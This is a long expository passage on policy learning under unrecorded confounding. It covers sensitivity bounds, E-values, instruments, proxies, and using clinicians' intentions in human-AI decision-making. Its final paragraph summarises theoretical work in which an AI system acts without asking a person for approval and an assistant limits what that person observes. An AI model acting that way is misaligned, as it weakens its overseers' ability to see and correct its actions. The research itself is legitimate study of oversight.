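The obvious remedy for a missing cue is to record it. Many studies of treatments use insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions but contain little about how a patient looked or what worried the doctor. Hospitals hold more information in free-text notes and images, and some now record consultations.

Wyss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment*, tested how much clinical notes add. They linked Medicare claims to records from a Boston-area hospital network and compared drugs whose relative risks they could roughly predict from trials or earlier studies. Software turned the notes into thousands of variables, such as single words and word pairs, and the researchers reweighted the patients so the two treatment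 groups resembled each other. A hazard ratio of 1 means both groups had the outcome at the same rate.

| Comparison and outcome | Expected hazard ratio | Unadjusted | Adjusted, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High against low dose of a stomach-acid drug, bleeding | Near 1 | 2.77 | 1.38 |
| ACE inhibitors against beta blockers, high potassium | Near 1 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers against opioids, kidney injury | Above 1 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

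Adjusting for claims data alone moved all three estimates in the expected direction. Adding the notes moved two of them further and did not change the third, a benefit that Wyss and colleagues call modest. The painkillers still appear to protect the kidneys, which they are known to harm, although the confidence interval just includes 1. Doctors probably avoided prescribing these drugs to patients with weak kidneys for reasons that neither the claims nor the notes fully record.

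Adjusting for more variables can also make an estimate worse if they predict treatment but have no bearing on the outcome. Wyss and colleagues looked through the strongest predictors of treatment and removed variables of this kind. Someone with clinical knowledge has to make that choice, so a richer record doesn't remove the need for causal assumptions.

*Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation* (Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 109,076 asthma patients. Claims alone showed recent self-harm in 0.7% of matched patients, while claims, coded records and notes together showed it in 2.8%. For sleep disorders, the figures were 1.4% and 6.5%. But 39.5% of patients had no notes relevant to the study. When a patient's notes don't mention sleep, the patient may sleep well or may never have been asked about it.

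Audio has a similar limit, since the ambient scribes in Toronto missed what nobody said aloud. Nobody can go back and record what doctors noticed in the millions of cases already on file, but an analyst who has only those files can still ask how much an unrecorded cue could change the answer.

### Limiting the cue's influence

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use a tool from statistics called the *marginal sensitivity model*. Let e(x) be the share of patients with record x who received a treatment, and e(x, u) the true probability for those among them with cue u. The model assumes that the odds differ by at most a factor of Γ:

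1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means that the cue has no influence on treatment. If doctors treat half of the patients with a given record, any such patient's true probability of treatment lies between 1/3 and 2/3 when Γ = 2, and between 1/10 and 9/10 when Γ = 9.

To evaluate giving everyone the same treatment, importance sampling weights each patient who received it by one over its probability. If W is the weight calculated from the record, the model implies that the true weight lies between

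1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1)

In the earlier example, doctors gave the drug mainly to frail patients and treated half of all patients, so W is 2 for everyone. The true weights must also average 2 in each arm, because each arm represents the whole hospital, which is twice its size. Kallus and Zhou stress this condition because it rules out worst cases that could not occur.

The doctors treated 90% of frail patients, at odds of 9 to 1, while the odds estimated from the record are even. The correct Γ is therefore 9, and the weights lie between 10/9 and 10. In a sample with 1,000 patients in each arm, 635 treated and 850 untreated patients survived. The weights in each arm sum to 2,000.

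1. For the lowest possible survival with the drug, give each survivor the minimum weight. They contribute 635 × 10/9 = 705.6, so survival is 705.6 / 2,000 = 35.3%. The patients who died carry the rest, about 3.5 each, which is within the limits.
2. For the highest survival with the drug, give each patient who died the minimum weight. They contribute 365 × 10/9 = 405.6, so survival is 1 − 405.6 / 2,000 = 79.7%.
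3. The same steps for the untreated patients give a minimum of 850 × (10/9) / 2,000 = 47.2% and a maximum of 1 − 150 × (10/9) / 2,000 = 91.7%.
4. The drug's effect on survival therefore lies between 35.3 − 91.7 = −56.4 percentage points and 79.7 − 47.2 = +32.5 points.

| Γ | Lowest effect (points) | Highest effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −21.5 | −21.5 |
| 2 | −41.1 | −4.9 |
| 3 | −47.7 | +5.7 |
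| 9 | −56.4 | +32.5 |
| No limit | −60.8 | +39.3 |

For small values of Γ, the upper limit on the weights matters as well. The 150 untreated patients who died can weigh at most 1 + Γ each, and the 365 treated patients who died must weigh at least 1 + 1/Γ. The highest possible effect reaches zero when

365 × (1 + 1/Γ) = 150 × (1 + Γ)

which gives Γ = 365/150 ≈ 2.4. So a cue that raises the chance of treatment from 50% to 71% could be enough to reverse an apparent loss of 21.5 points. The bounds do contain the true effect of +12.5 points at Γ = 9, but they are too wide to reveal whether the drug helps.

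The bounds are wide partly because the model limits only the cue's link to treatment. It allows the cue to predict survival perfectly, which frailty does not. More patients would not narrow the bounds, since these calculations already treat the survival rates as exact.

The right Γ can't be determined from the record. Kallus and Zhou mention the suggestion of leaving out a recorded variable, such as age, measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and asking whether a hidden cue could matter more. This gives a scale for judging Γ, but it could easily mislead. Doctors look at the patient because the chart is incomplete, so what they see may influence them more than anything in the chart.

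Kallus and Zhou also offer a version for hidden cues that matter only in exceptional cases, like Meehl's broken leg. It adds a limit on how far the weights may depart, on average, from the recorded ones, so a few patients, but not all, can have extreme weights.

### Policies that allow for the worst case

To turn such bounds into a policy, Kallus and Zhou have the developer choose a baseline, such as treating nobody or following the current guideline. For each candidate policy, their method finds the permitted weights that make it look worst compared with the baseline, then picks the candidate with the best worst case. Since the baseline can't be worse than itself, the method departs from it only when the change improves on it under every permitted set of weights. Kallus and Zhou prove that, if Γ is large enough to cover the real cue, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart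 from an error that shrinks as the data grow. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which builds on the same model, notes that finding the worst weights takes only a one-dimensional search.

Kallus and Zhou motivate this caution with hormone replacement therapy. Observational data had suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the hormone arm of a large trial early because heart disease was more common in it. In a case study that combined the two datasets with some simulated quantities, they report that ordinary policy learning caused harm, while their method could improve on the baseline.

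In the frailty example, the guarantee holds but has limited value. At Γ = 9, a hospital would keep its baseline policy, whether that is treating nobody (65% of patients survive) or treating everybody (77.5% survive). If a hospital that treats everybody wrongly assumed Γ = 2, treating nobody would seem to save at least 4.9 more patients in every hundred, so the hospital would switch and survival would fall to 65%.

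The hospital also cannot use its doctors' own practice as the baseline, because a baseline must depend only on the record, and the doctors respond to frailty. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that when hidden confounders may affect both the reward and what happens next, no policy based on the record is certain to match the expert. In their worst case, each action works only for the patients to whom experts actually gave it. In the frailty example, treating everyone would then save 31.75% of patients and treating nobody would save 42.5%, compared with 74.25% under the doctors.

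This worst case is far-fetched, but it is consistent with the data. Finding bounds of this kind is called *partial identification*, because the data narrow the range of possible answers without determining a single one. But when the hidden cue affects only the reward or only the next situation, Ruan and colleagues give algorithms that can certify a policy as at least as good as the expert, though only if the worst-case shortfall they calculate is zero or less.

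### Why uncertainty grows over many decisions

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows how a weak cue can badly distort the evaluation of a long course of treatment. In its example, a hidden coin toss decides whether a patient recovers and treatment has no effect, but at every step doctors are slightly more likely to treat the patients who will recover.

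Their Γ compares two patients with the same record but different cues, whereas Kallus and Zhou's compares a patient's true odds with the odds estimated from the record. Frailty has a Γ of 9 on the Kallus and Zhou scale and 81 on this one, so analysts can't use a value from one model in the other.

With Γ = 2 on the scale of Namkoong and colleagues, doctors treat 59% of the patients who will recover and 41% of the others at each step. Among patients treated at all T steps, the odds of recovery are Γ^(T/2) to 1. After ten steps they are 32 to 1, so an evaluation would estimate a recovery rate of 97% for always treating and 3% for never treating, although the true rate is 50% for both. The sepsis records used for the AI Clinician have about 14 decisions per patient, which would make the odds 128 to 1.

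Namkoong and colleagues conclude that evaluations from records are almost always unreliable if hidden cues may affect every decision. They derive useful bounds by assuming that the cue affects only one decision. In their sepsis simulation, an unrecorded illness influences whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, and after that the team follows protocols based on recorded measurements.

A simple bound would divide every positive result by Γ. Theirs is tighter because it requires the unknown weights to average 1, just as the weights in the frailty example had to average 2. They set the true Γ to 5 and tested how large the assumed Γ could be with the bounds still showing that antibiotics were better. The limit was 5.6 with their method, which covers the true value, but only 1.75 with the simple bound.

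How well this carries over to real hospitals depends on whether the assumption about later decisions holds there. The assumption is plausible for a team that follows a strict protocol, but much less plausible for vasopressor doses, which clinicians adjust for days while looking at the patient.

### E-values

Many medical papers summarise the threat from hidden confounders in one number. The *E-value* is the weakest association that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed effect completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

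E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

and for a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. In the frailty example, the risk of death is 36.5% with the drug and 15% without it, a ratio of 2.43. The E-value is 2.43 + √(2.43 × 1.43) ≈ 4.3. Frailty exceeds that on both counts, because it is nine times as common among treated patients and multiplies the risk of death by six to eight.

But the E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so it can't show whether such a confounder exists. Two studies with the same risk ratio have the same E-value even if one recorded frailty carefully and the other recorded only age. The E-value also measures only the confounding needed to reduce the effect to zero, whereas in this example the true effect is in the opposite direction.

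*Enhancing evidence-based care using trial emulation in electronic health records*, a typical application, reports an E-value of 1.98 for the diabetes drug empagliflozin and deaths from any cause, and argues that researchers are unlikely to have overlooked a confounder that strong. An E-value of 1.98 corresponds to a risk reduction of only about a quarter. A doctor's impression that a patient is in decline could plausibly double both the chance of going without a new drug and the chance of dying. The agreement between the study's estimates and those of a randomised trial is better support for its result.

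*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gives language models the details of four published studies and asks them to name possible confounders and calculate the number for the sensitivity analysis. Naming confounders may be more useful than calculating the number. Doctors who treat such patients could then judge whether any of the suggested confounders influenced their decisions.

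### Instruments

An *instrument* is a recorded source of variation that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses the example of air fares. Airlines charge more and sell more tickets during holidays, so a system that learns from sales data may predict that raising fares would increase sales. Fuel costs also change fares, but they don't change how much people want to fly. Comparing sales when fuel is expensive and when it is cheap therefore isolates the effect of the fare.

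An instrument can recover the right answer in the frailty example. Suppose patients see one of two doctors at random, and one doctor prescribes the drug more readily.

| | Frail patients treated | Robust patients treated | All patients treated | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 100% | 20% | 60% | 75.5% |
| Doctor B | 80% | 0% | 40% | 73.0% |

The record contains only the last two columns, but they are enough to estimate the treatment's effect. Doctor A's treatment rate is 20 percentage points higher and survival rate is 2.5 points higher, so the estimated effect is 2.5 / 20 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. This is the effect on the patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. It is also correct for the whole hospital, because half of those patients are frail, the same share as in the hospital overall. If all of them were frail, the estimate would be 20 points,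 which would be wrong for the whole hospital. The estimate would also be wrong if Doctor A gave better care in other ways.

Shao and colleagues apply this idea to imitation. They assume that the recorded action is

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

where sₜ is the recorded situation, uₜ the expert's cue and εₜ noise that nobody sees. In their airline example, uₜ is the season and εₜ the operating costs. The system can infer the season only partly, so its target is the expert's average intended action given the history hₜ:

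π(hₜ) = E[π_E(sₜ, uₜ) | hₜ]

An ordinary clone learns E[aₜ | hₜ] instead, which equals π(hₜ) + E[εₜ | hₜ]. The extra term isn't zero, because the noise affects both the recorded situation and the action. Higher costs reduce the recorded profit and raise the price, so the clone learns to respond to low profit by charging more.

To remove this term, Shao and colleagues assume that noise from k steps ago is unrelated to the noise now. The history up to that point, hₜ₋ₖ, can then serve as the instrument, and the target policy satisfies the *moment condition*

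E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

Given the older history, the policy's errors average to zero. The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model to generate the latest k steps from the older history. It then fits the policy to these generated steps, where the noise no longer links the situation to the action in the same way.

DML-IL earned the highest average reward of the imitation methods in all four simulated tests, one on ticket pricing and three on robots that had to match a changing target speed known only to the expert. In ticket pricing, ordinary clones did little better than random behaviour, even when they had the history. A method that removed the noise but ignored the cue scored between the clones and DML-IL.

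The results depend on k. In one test the noise lasted ten steps, but Shao and colleagues gave the algorithm smaller values of k. On their reward scale, 1 matches an expert undisturbed by noise and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Assumed k | Running robot | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A developer could choose a large k to be safe, but older history is less informative about the present. In ticket pricing, when the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did only about as well as the method that ignores the cue. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data generally can't verify k, and that the method doesn't suit much of healthcare, where hidden influences rarely have a purely additive effect on the action.

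The moment condition also does not single out the target policy by itself, because a policy that ignores the last k steps and takes the average action that followed the older history satisfies it too. The result therefore depends on which policies the developer allows. Another weakness is that the target policy treats past actions in the history as an expert's, which can lead to self-delusion once the system acts on its own. This may matter little in the robot tasks, since the robot's recorded positions reveal the target speed.

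### Proxies

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden cue imperfectly. Suppose the hospital didn't record frailty but did record whether patients used a walking aid at home and whether they had a weak grip. Of the frail patients, 80% use a walking aid and 75% have a weak grip. Of the robust patients, 20% use a walking aid and 25% have a weak grip. Assume that walking-aid use and grip strength are related only through frailty, and that neither directly affects the doctors' choice or survival.

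Adjusting for grip and walking aid as if they were ordinary variables still gives the wrong sign. The estimated effect improves only from −21.5 points to −10.9, because patients who match on both still differ in frailty. *Proximal* methods instead use the relationship between the two proxies.

| | Share with a walking aid | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, weak grip | 77.9% | 61.25% |
| Treated, normal grip | 65.0% | 68.75% |
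| Untreated, weak grip | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Untreated, normal grip | 22.1% | 88.2% |

Among treated patients, survival falls by 7.5 points as the share with a walking aid rises by 12.9 points, or 0.583 points for each point. Both changes come from the same difference in frailty. In the whole hospital, 50% of patients have a walking aid, so the analyst extends the line from 65% down to 50%:

68.75 + 15 × 0.583 = 77.5% survival if everyone is treated

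For untreated patients, the slope is 0.833, and the line runs from 35% up to 50%:

77.5 − 15 × 0.833 = 65% survival if nobody is treated

The difference is 12.5 points, the true effect. The analyst never learns who is frail, or how often frail patients use a walking aid.

The calculation fails if the proxies have connections that don't go through frailty. If doctors prescribe the drug because they see the walking aid, the frequency of walking aids among treated patients no longer reflects only frailty. The calculation also fails if frailty has three levels that affect survival differently, because a yes-or-no proxy can't distinguish them. Researchers call the requirement that a proxy distinguish all the levels *invertibility*. Even when this requirement is met, weak proxies make the line unreliable, because a small error in its slope produces a large error when the line is extended far.

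In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) use proxies to correct the estimated reward of each action in systems that learn a model of the environment and plan with it. But their method takes the probabilities of what happens next from the record, averaged over the cues that led experts to choose that action. If experts give a drug more often to frail patients, who also deteriorate faster, the model could still attribute the deterioration to the drug. The correction is therefore most convincing when the cue affects the reward but not what happens next.

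Other recent work uses data from several settings. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) addresses how to estimate a drug's effect in a setting where only a proxy for the confounder is available, using fuller data from settings where the confounder is more or less common. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) combine proxies and instruments from different datasets when none is sufficient alone, in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. Their system then chooses the policy with the best worst case, which protects it against having too little data but not against a false assumption about which variable is a valid proxy.

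*Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) presents PROBE, a method meant to relax that assumption by working without being told which role each proxy plays. The researchers took real datasets, hid one variable and generated proxies from it, so that they knew the right answer. PROBE was the most accurate method on one dataset of twins and among the three most accurate on two others. They also tested it with images as proxies, which suggests a use for scans or photographs that show a patient's condition when nobody has coded it. However, the researchers built the proxies to follow the rules that the method relies on, and nobody can be sure that a hospital's variables follow them.

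### What each method has to assume

| Method | Main assumption | What data can test |
|---|---|---|
| Recording more | The record now covers everything that influenced both decision and outcome | Whether the new data change the estimate, but not whether something is still missing |
| Bounds without a limit on the cue | The outcome has a known range | Little needs testing, but the bounds are very wide |
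| Bounds with Γ | The cue shifts the odds of treatment by at most Γ | How strongly recorded variables shift the odds, which is only a guide |
| E-value | No confounder as strong as the E-value exists | Nothing directly |
| Instrument | It changes the action and has no other link with the outcome | Whether it changes the action; other links only indirectly |
| History as an instrument | Noise adds to the action and fades within k steps | Indirect signs of a wrong k |
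| Proxies | They have the right connections and distinguish every level of the cue | Whether they are strongly related, but not most of the missing connections |

Methods that give a precise answer need detailed knowledge of how the data arose, similar to what the causal diagrams behind the π-backdoor criterion encode. Methods that need less knowledge often can't determine whether a treatment helps. For a hospital that already has a reasonable guideline, a wide range of possible effects may still be enough, since it shows that the record alone doesn't justify changing the guideline.

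Using several methods on the same data can expose a false assumption that no single method would reveal. In the frailty example, the instrument and the proxies both give an estimate of +12.5 points, which lies outside the bounds for any Γ below about 3.7. An analyst who had assumed a Γ of 2 would therefore see a conflict, though not which assumption caused it. Since the two estimates agree despite relying on different assumptions, the analyst would have good reason to doubt Γ first.

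## Using the expert's decision as a source of information

A doctor's intended treatment decision reveals something about a patient's frailty, just as grip strength and walking aids do. In the frailty example, 90% of the patients whom doctors choose to treat are frail, compared with 10% of the others. A system that can't observe frailty could therefore ask the doctor what she intends before it decides. Her intention is a useful measurement of the unrecorded cue even if she doesn't name the cue or isn't aware of it.

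### The greedy casino

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine a casino with two new slot machines. Half of the players are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half of the time. Whether a player is drunk and whether the lights are blinking together determine which machine the player picks. The players don't know this, but the casino does, and it has fitted the machines with sensors that adjust the chance of winning.

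| Situation | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out | Players pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, lights blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights off | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

The four situations are equally likely, so the average chance of winning is:

- (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15% for the players' own choices
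- (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% for always playing machine 1
- (50 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 30% for always playing machine 2
- (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45% for doing the opposite of what the player intends

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors who assign players to machines at random measure a rate of exactly 30%, but ordinary customers win half as often.

Reversing the player's choice works without any sensor. Someone who is about to play machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, and machine 2 is better in both situations. The player's intended choice is therefore enough to identify the better machine, even though it doesn't show whether the player is drunk. Even a player who knew everything in the table could not win more than 45% of the time.

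An analyst could discover this rule by combining the customers' results with the inspectors'. Half of the players whom the inspectors send to machine 2 would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15% of the time, as customers do. If q is the winning rate of the other half, then

30% = ½ × 15% + ½ × q

so q is 45%. Neither dataset is enough alone, because each shows the two machines as equally good. The subtraction works only when there are two options. With more, someone has to ask each player what they intend and then assign a machine at random.

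In simulations of 1,000 pulls, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the intention won about 150 fewer times than a player who knew everything. An algorithm that used the intention as an input fell short by about 11 wins, and one that also started from the customers' results fell short by about one.

The inspectors' experiment was flawless, but the best rule based on it wins only 30% of the time. A fully automated rule can therefore do worse than one that consults a person, even someone whose own choices win less often than random ones. The gamblers' intentions are useful because their mistakes are consistent, and would provide no information if the gamblers chose at random.

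Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best rule that uses the intention is never worse than the best rule that doesn't, since it can ignore the intention. The two are equally good when no hidden confounder links the choice to the outcome. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) calls a rule that takes someone else's decision as an input a *super-policy*, and points out that the roles can be reversed, so that a doctor uses an AI system's recommendation as a clue to data she hasn't seen.

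These guarantees apply to the best possible rule, which a developer still has to find. Whether to follow a person's decision or do the opposite seems to depend on the person, since a few bail judges improved on a risk score but many did not.

### Obtaining the intention

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) objects that the casino argument doesn't apply to a program's own intentions. A gambler may not know why he wants to play a machine, but a program's interface defines its inputs, so its developer already knows what its choices depend on. This is correct, and it fits the earlier finding that a system learns nothing about a hidden cue from its own choices. To provide information about the cue, an intention has to come from someone who perceives something the system doesn't.

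*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) raises a more practical objection. Overruling a doctor or a patient is often impossible or unethical, so there may be no data on what happens when someone does the opposite of what they intended. If a randomised trial of two treatments already exists, the subtraction from the casino example avoids this problem, but only if the patients in the trial resemble those whose doctors chose treatments freely.

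Intentions are harder to collect when care involves a series of decisions. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) note that people have little reason to think about a choice they can't enforce, and that their answers may become unreliable after an algorithm has repeatedly contradicted them. Under their *initiation regimes*, the doctor is in charge at first. At each step, the system uses the record and the doctor's intended action to assess whether switching to the algorithm is likely to give a better result. If so, the algorithm takes over permanently; this happens early for some patients and never for others. The algorithm continues to use the doctor's earlier choices as information.

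An initiation regime can leave every decision to the doctor or every decision to the algorithm, so the best regime does at least as well as either. But an ordinary trial doesn't provide enough data to find it. In Laurendeau and colleagues' example, 630 people with chronic lower back pain received randomly assigned treatments in two stages, three months apart, and nobody recorded what their physicians would have recommended. That information could come from similar patients whose physicians chose freely, or from new trials designed to collect it.

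### When better information changes no decision

In the frailty example, asking the doctor which patients she wants to treat would not improve the policy. Among those patients, 63.5% survive with the drug and 45% without it. Among the others, 91.5% survive with it and 85% without it. Her intention greatly improves the prediction of who will survive, but the drug raises survival in both groups, so the best policy is still to treat everyone.

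Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, define a quantity that captures the difference. Suppose a system would choose action a_x on the basis of the record x. An expert then provides information h, which changes the probabilities of the possible states of the world. The *boundary regret* is what the system would lose by sticking to its original action:

BR(x, h) = expected reward of the best action given x and h − expected reward of a_x given x and h

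The boundary regret is zero if a_x is still the best action after the expert's decision is known. Shah and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the value of consulting the expert equals the average boundary regret over everything the expert might say. This holds because the updated probabilities average out to the original ones. If the system never changes its action, its expected reward is therefore the same with or without the expert, so any gain has to come from cases in which the action changes.

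Each of the Flemish children can be either referred to hospital or sent home. Doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six low-risk children with serious infections and about 44 of the other 3,363. Suppose the charts don't distinguish these children from one another and referral always catches an infection. The table gives the total loss under three policies, counting each needless referral as 1.

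| Cost of one missed infection | Refer nobody | Refer the 46 with a gut feeling | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 54 | 80 | 3,363 |
| 99 | 594 | 440 | 3,363 |
| 999 | 5,994 | 4,040 | 3,363 |

The gut feeling is useful only in the middle row, where it reduces the total from 594 to 440. That reduction of 154 is a boundary regret of about 3.3 for each of the 46 children who prompted a gut feeling and zero for the rest. In the top row, even these children's 4.3% risk is too low to justify a referral. In the bottom row, even the 0.12% risk among the other children is high enough. The gut feeling therefore changes the best decision only if a missed infection is between 22 and about 830 times as bad as a needless referral, though it improves the prediction equally whatever that ratio is.

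An expert can therefore pass ExpertTest, which tests for information beyond the record, and still not be worth consulting. However, the calculation assumes a fixed list of actions. A doctor with a gut feeling might ask the mother to bring the child back that evening, and an easy third option like that could make the feeling useful in cases where referral alone would not.

### Chest X-rays with three sets of costs

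Shah and colleagues tested the distinction on 500 chest X-rays. They formed 25 pairs by matching an AI classifier with each of five radiologists for each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. They treated the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. For each image, they estimated how much the radiologist's reading improved the prediction and how much boundary regret it produced. They repeated the comparison with three sets of rewards, which determine how probable a disease must be before the system should act on it.

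| Costs of errors | Act if the probability exceeds | Correlation between better prediction and boundary regret | Pairs with any boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| A missed disease is five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| A false alarm is five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97% |

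The last column covers the 10% of images on which the classifier and the radiologist disagreed most. When false alarms were penalized very heavily, 97% of these disagreements still left the best action unchanged, because the combined probability rarely rose above 5/6. The correlation in that row comes from only seven pairs, so its exact value means little.

How bad each kind of error is also affects which images a radiologist should review. When radiologists could review only a tenth of the images and all errors were equally bad, choosing images by expected boundary regret led to 8.8 more correct decisions per 100 images. Choosing the images closest to the threshold led to 7.4 more, choosing those where the radiologist's reading was expected to improve the prediction most led to 4.6, and choosing at random led to 3.9. When false alarms were very harmful, no method helped much. In another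 test, a missed disease was five times as bad as a false alarm, but the researchers ranked the images as if the two were equally bad. When radiologists could review up to a fifth of the images, this ranking selected none of the images that the correct ranking would have selected.

The reported gains are probably too large. When false positives and false negatives counted equally, having radiologists review a random half of the images raised the share of correct decisions by 20 percentage points, which implies that the classifier alone was wrong on at least about 40% of images. The researchers adjusted the classifier's probabilities by a single scaling factor before comparing it with the radiologists. The regression that added the radiologist's reading was more flexible and could also correct a general tendency to over- or underestimate disease, so some of the gain credited to radiologists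 may come from correcting the classifier. The radiologists also saw only the images, so the study measures how well they read them, not what they know about the patients.

### Radiologists with the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists information that the AI system lacked. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess past cases, always with the chest X-ray. In a two-by-two design, the radiologists also saw the AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's reason for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. Hospitals have this information, but privacy rules and practical obstacles make it difficult to use in training AI systems. They measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced chest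 radiologists.

The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI predictions did not improve them on average, even though the predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did move towards the predictions, but their assessments got better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

A person who combined the evidence correctly could not do worse on average by seeing more of it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray.

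Suppose that one in ten patients has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The AI flags the patient because of the same shadow, so the flag adds no information. If the radiologist treats it as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, she gets 16 to 9, or 64%, and reports pneumonia even though the patient probably does not have it.

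If she also gives the AI only half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by two (the square root of four). The odds become 8 to 9, or 47%, so she doesn't report the disease. In this case, distrusting the AI makes up for counting the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues prove that assistance would still help if underweighting were the only mistake, while treating overlapping evidence as independent can make it harmful. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) also find that neglecting the overlap can cause harm, using a mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. Encouraging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

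Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar result for fact-checking. The best policy there is to automate cases where the AI is confident and leave uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction adds almost nothing. They attribute the weak response to the AI more to people's overconfidence in their own judgement than to doubts about the AI.

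Dividing the work this way carries a risk that may not show up in average performance. The AI's confidence depends only on its own inputs, so it can be confident and wrong when those inputs lack the decisive fact. The old pneumonia models rated asthma patients as low-risk, and a rule that acted automatically on confident predictions could have sent them home before any doctor considered them. It would be safer to also check a random sample of the confident cases.

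### Overriding a sales forecast

People tend to rely on an algorithm's advice to the same extent whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this *naïve advice weighting*. A person takes a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights in every case.

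Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. The first will be on promotion. The algorithm has no data on this, but a manager knows about it and correctly predicts 160. She has no extra information about the second product and guesses 130, but the algorithm's 100 is right. If she always averages her prediction with the algorithm's, she forecasts 130 for the first product and 115 for the second.

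| Product | Actual sales | Algorithm | Manager alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On promotion | 160 | 100 | 160 | 130 |
| No special information | 100 | 100 | 130 | 115 |

She would have made no error if she had completely overridden the algorithm for the first product, where she has useful information, and accepted its forecast for the second, where she doesn't. Instead, she overrides it too little for the first product and too much for the second.

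In an online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used them. This makes sense, because people can't tell which of their information is new unless they know what the algorithm already has. A third experiment encouraged participants to stop averaging and adjust the algorithm's predictions only to account for their private information, which reduced the error by 34%.

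These experiments suggest asking experts what they know beyond the recorded data, rather than asking for their own estimate. A doctor's own estimate of the risk mixes what is in the chart with what she noticed. If the hospital instead asks what she knows that the chart doesn't contain, and how far that should move the estimate, it is less likely to count the chart twice. The participants were forecasting product demand online, though, and a gut feeling that a doctor can't explain may be harder to separate from the rest of her judgement.

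### Systems that choose when to defer

A system that decides when to consult someone may do so less often when that person knows more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an AI system that want the same outcome but observe different things. The system can act, shut itself down, or wait for the person to allow or block the action. In one example, the system knows which of two types of file-deletion code it has, and the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system. One of the six combinations crashes the computer. If she can see only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the system always to wait for her, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full version number, the best average payoff rises to 4/3, but the system then runs the first type of code without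 asking and waits only when it has the second. A request for approval therefore reveals which type of code she is judging, so she can make better use of what she knows about her computer. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information never lowers the payoff if both sides play as well as possible, even when it makes the system defer less. If she ignores what a request implies, however, more information can also lower the payoff. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant that shares a person's goals may need to limit what she observes to communicate something more important.

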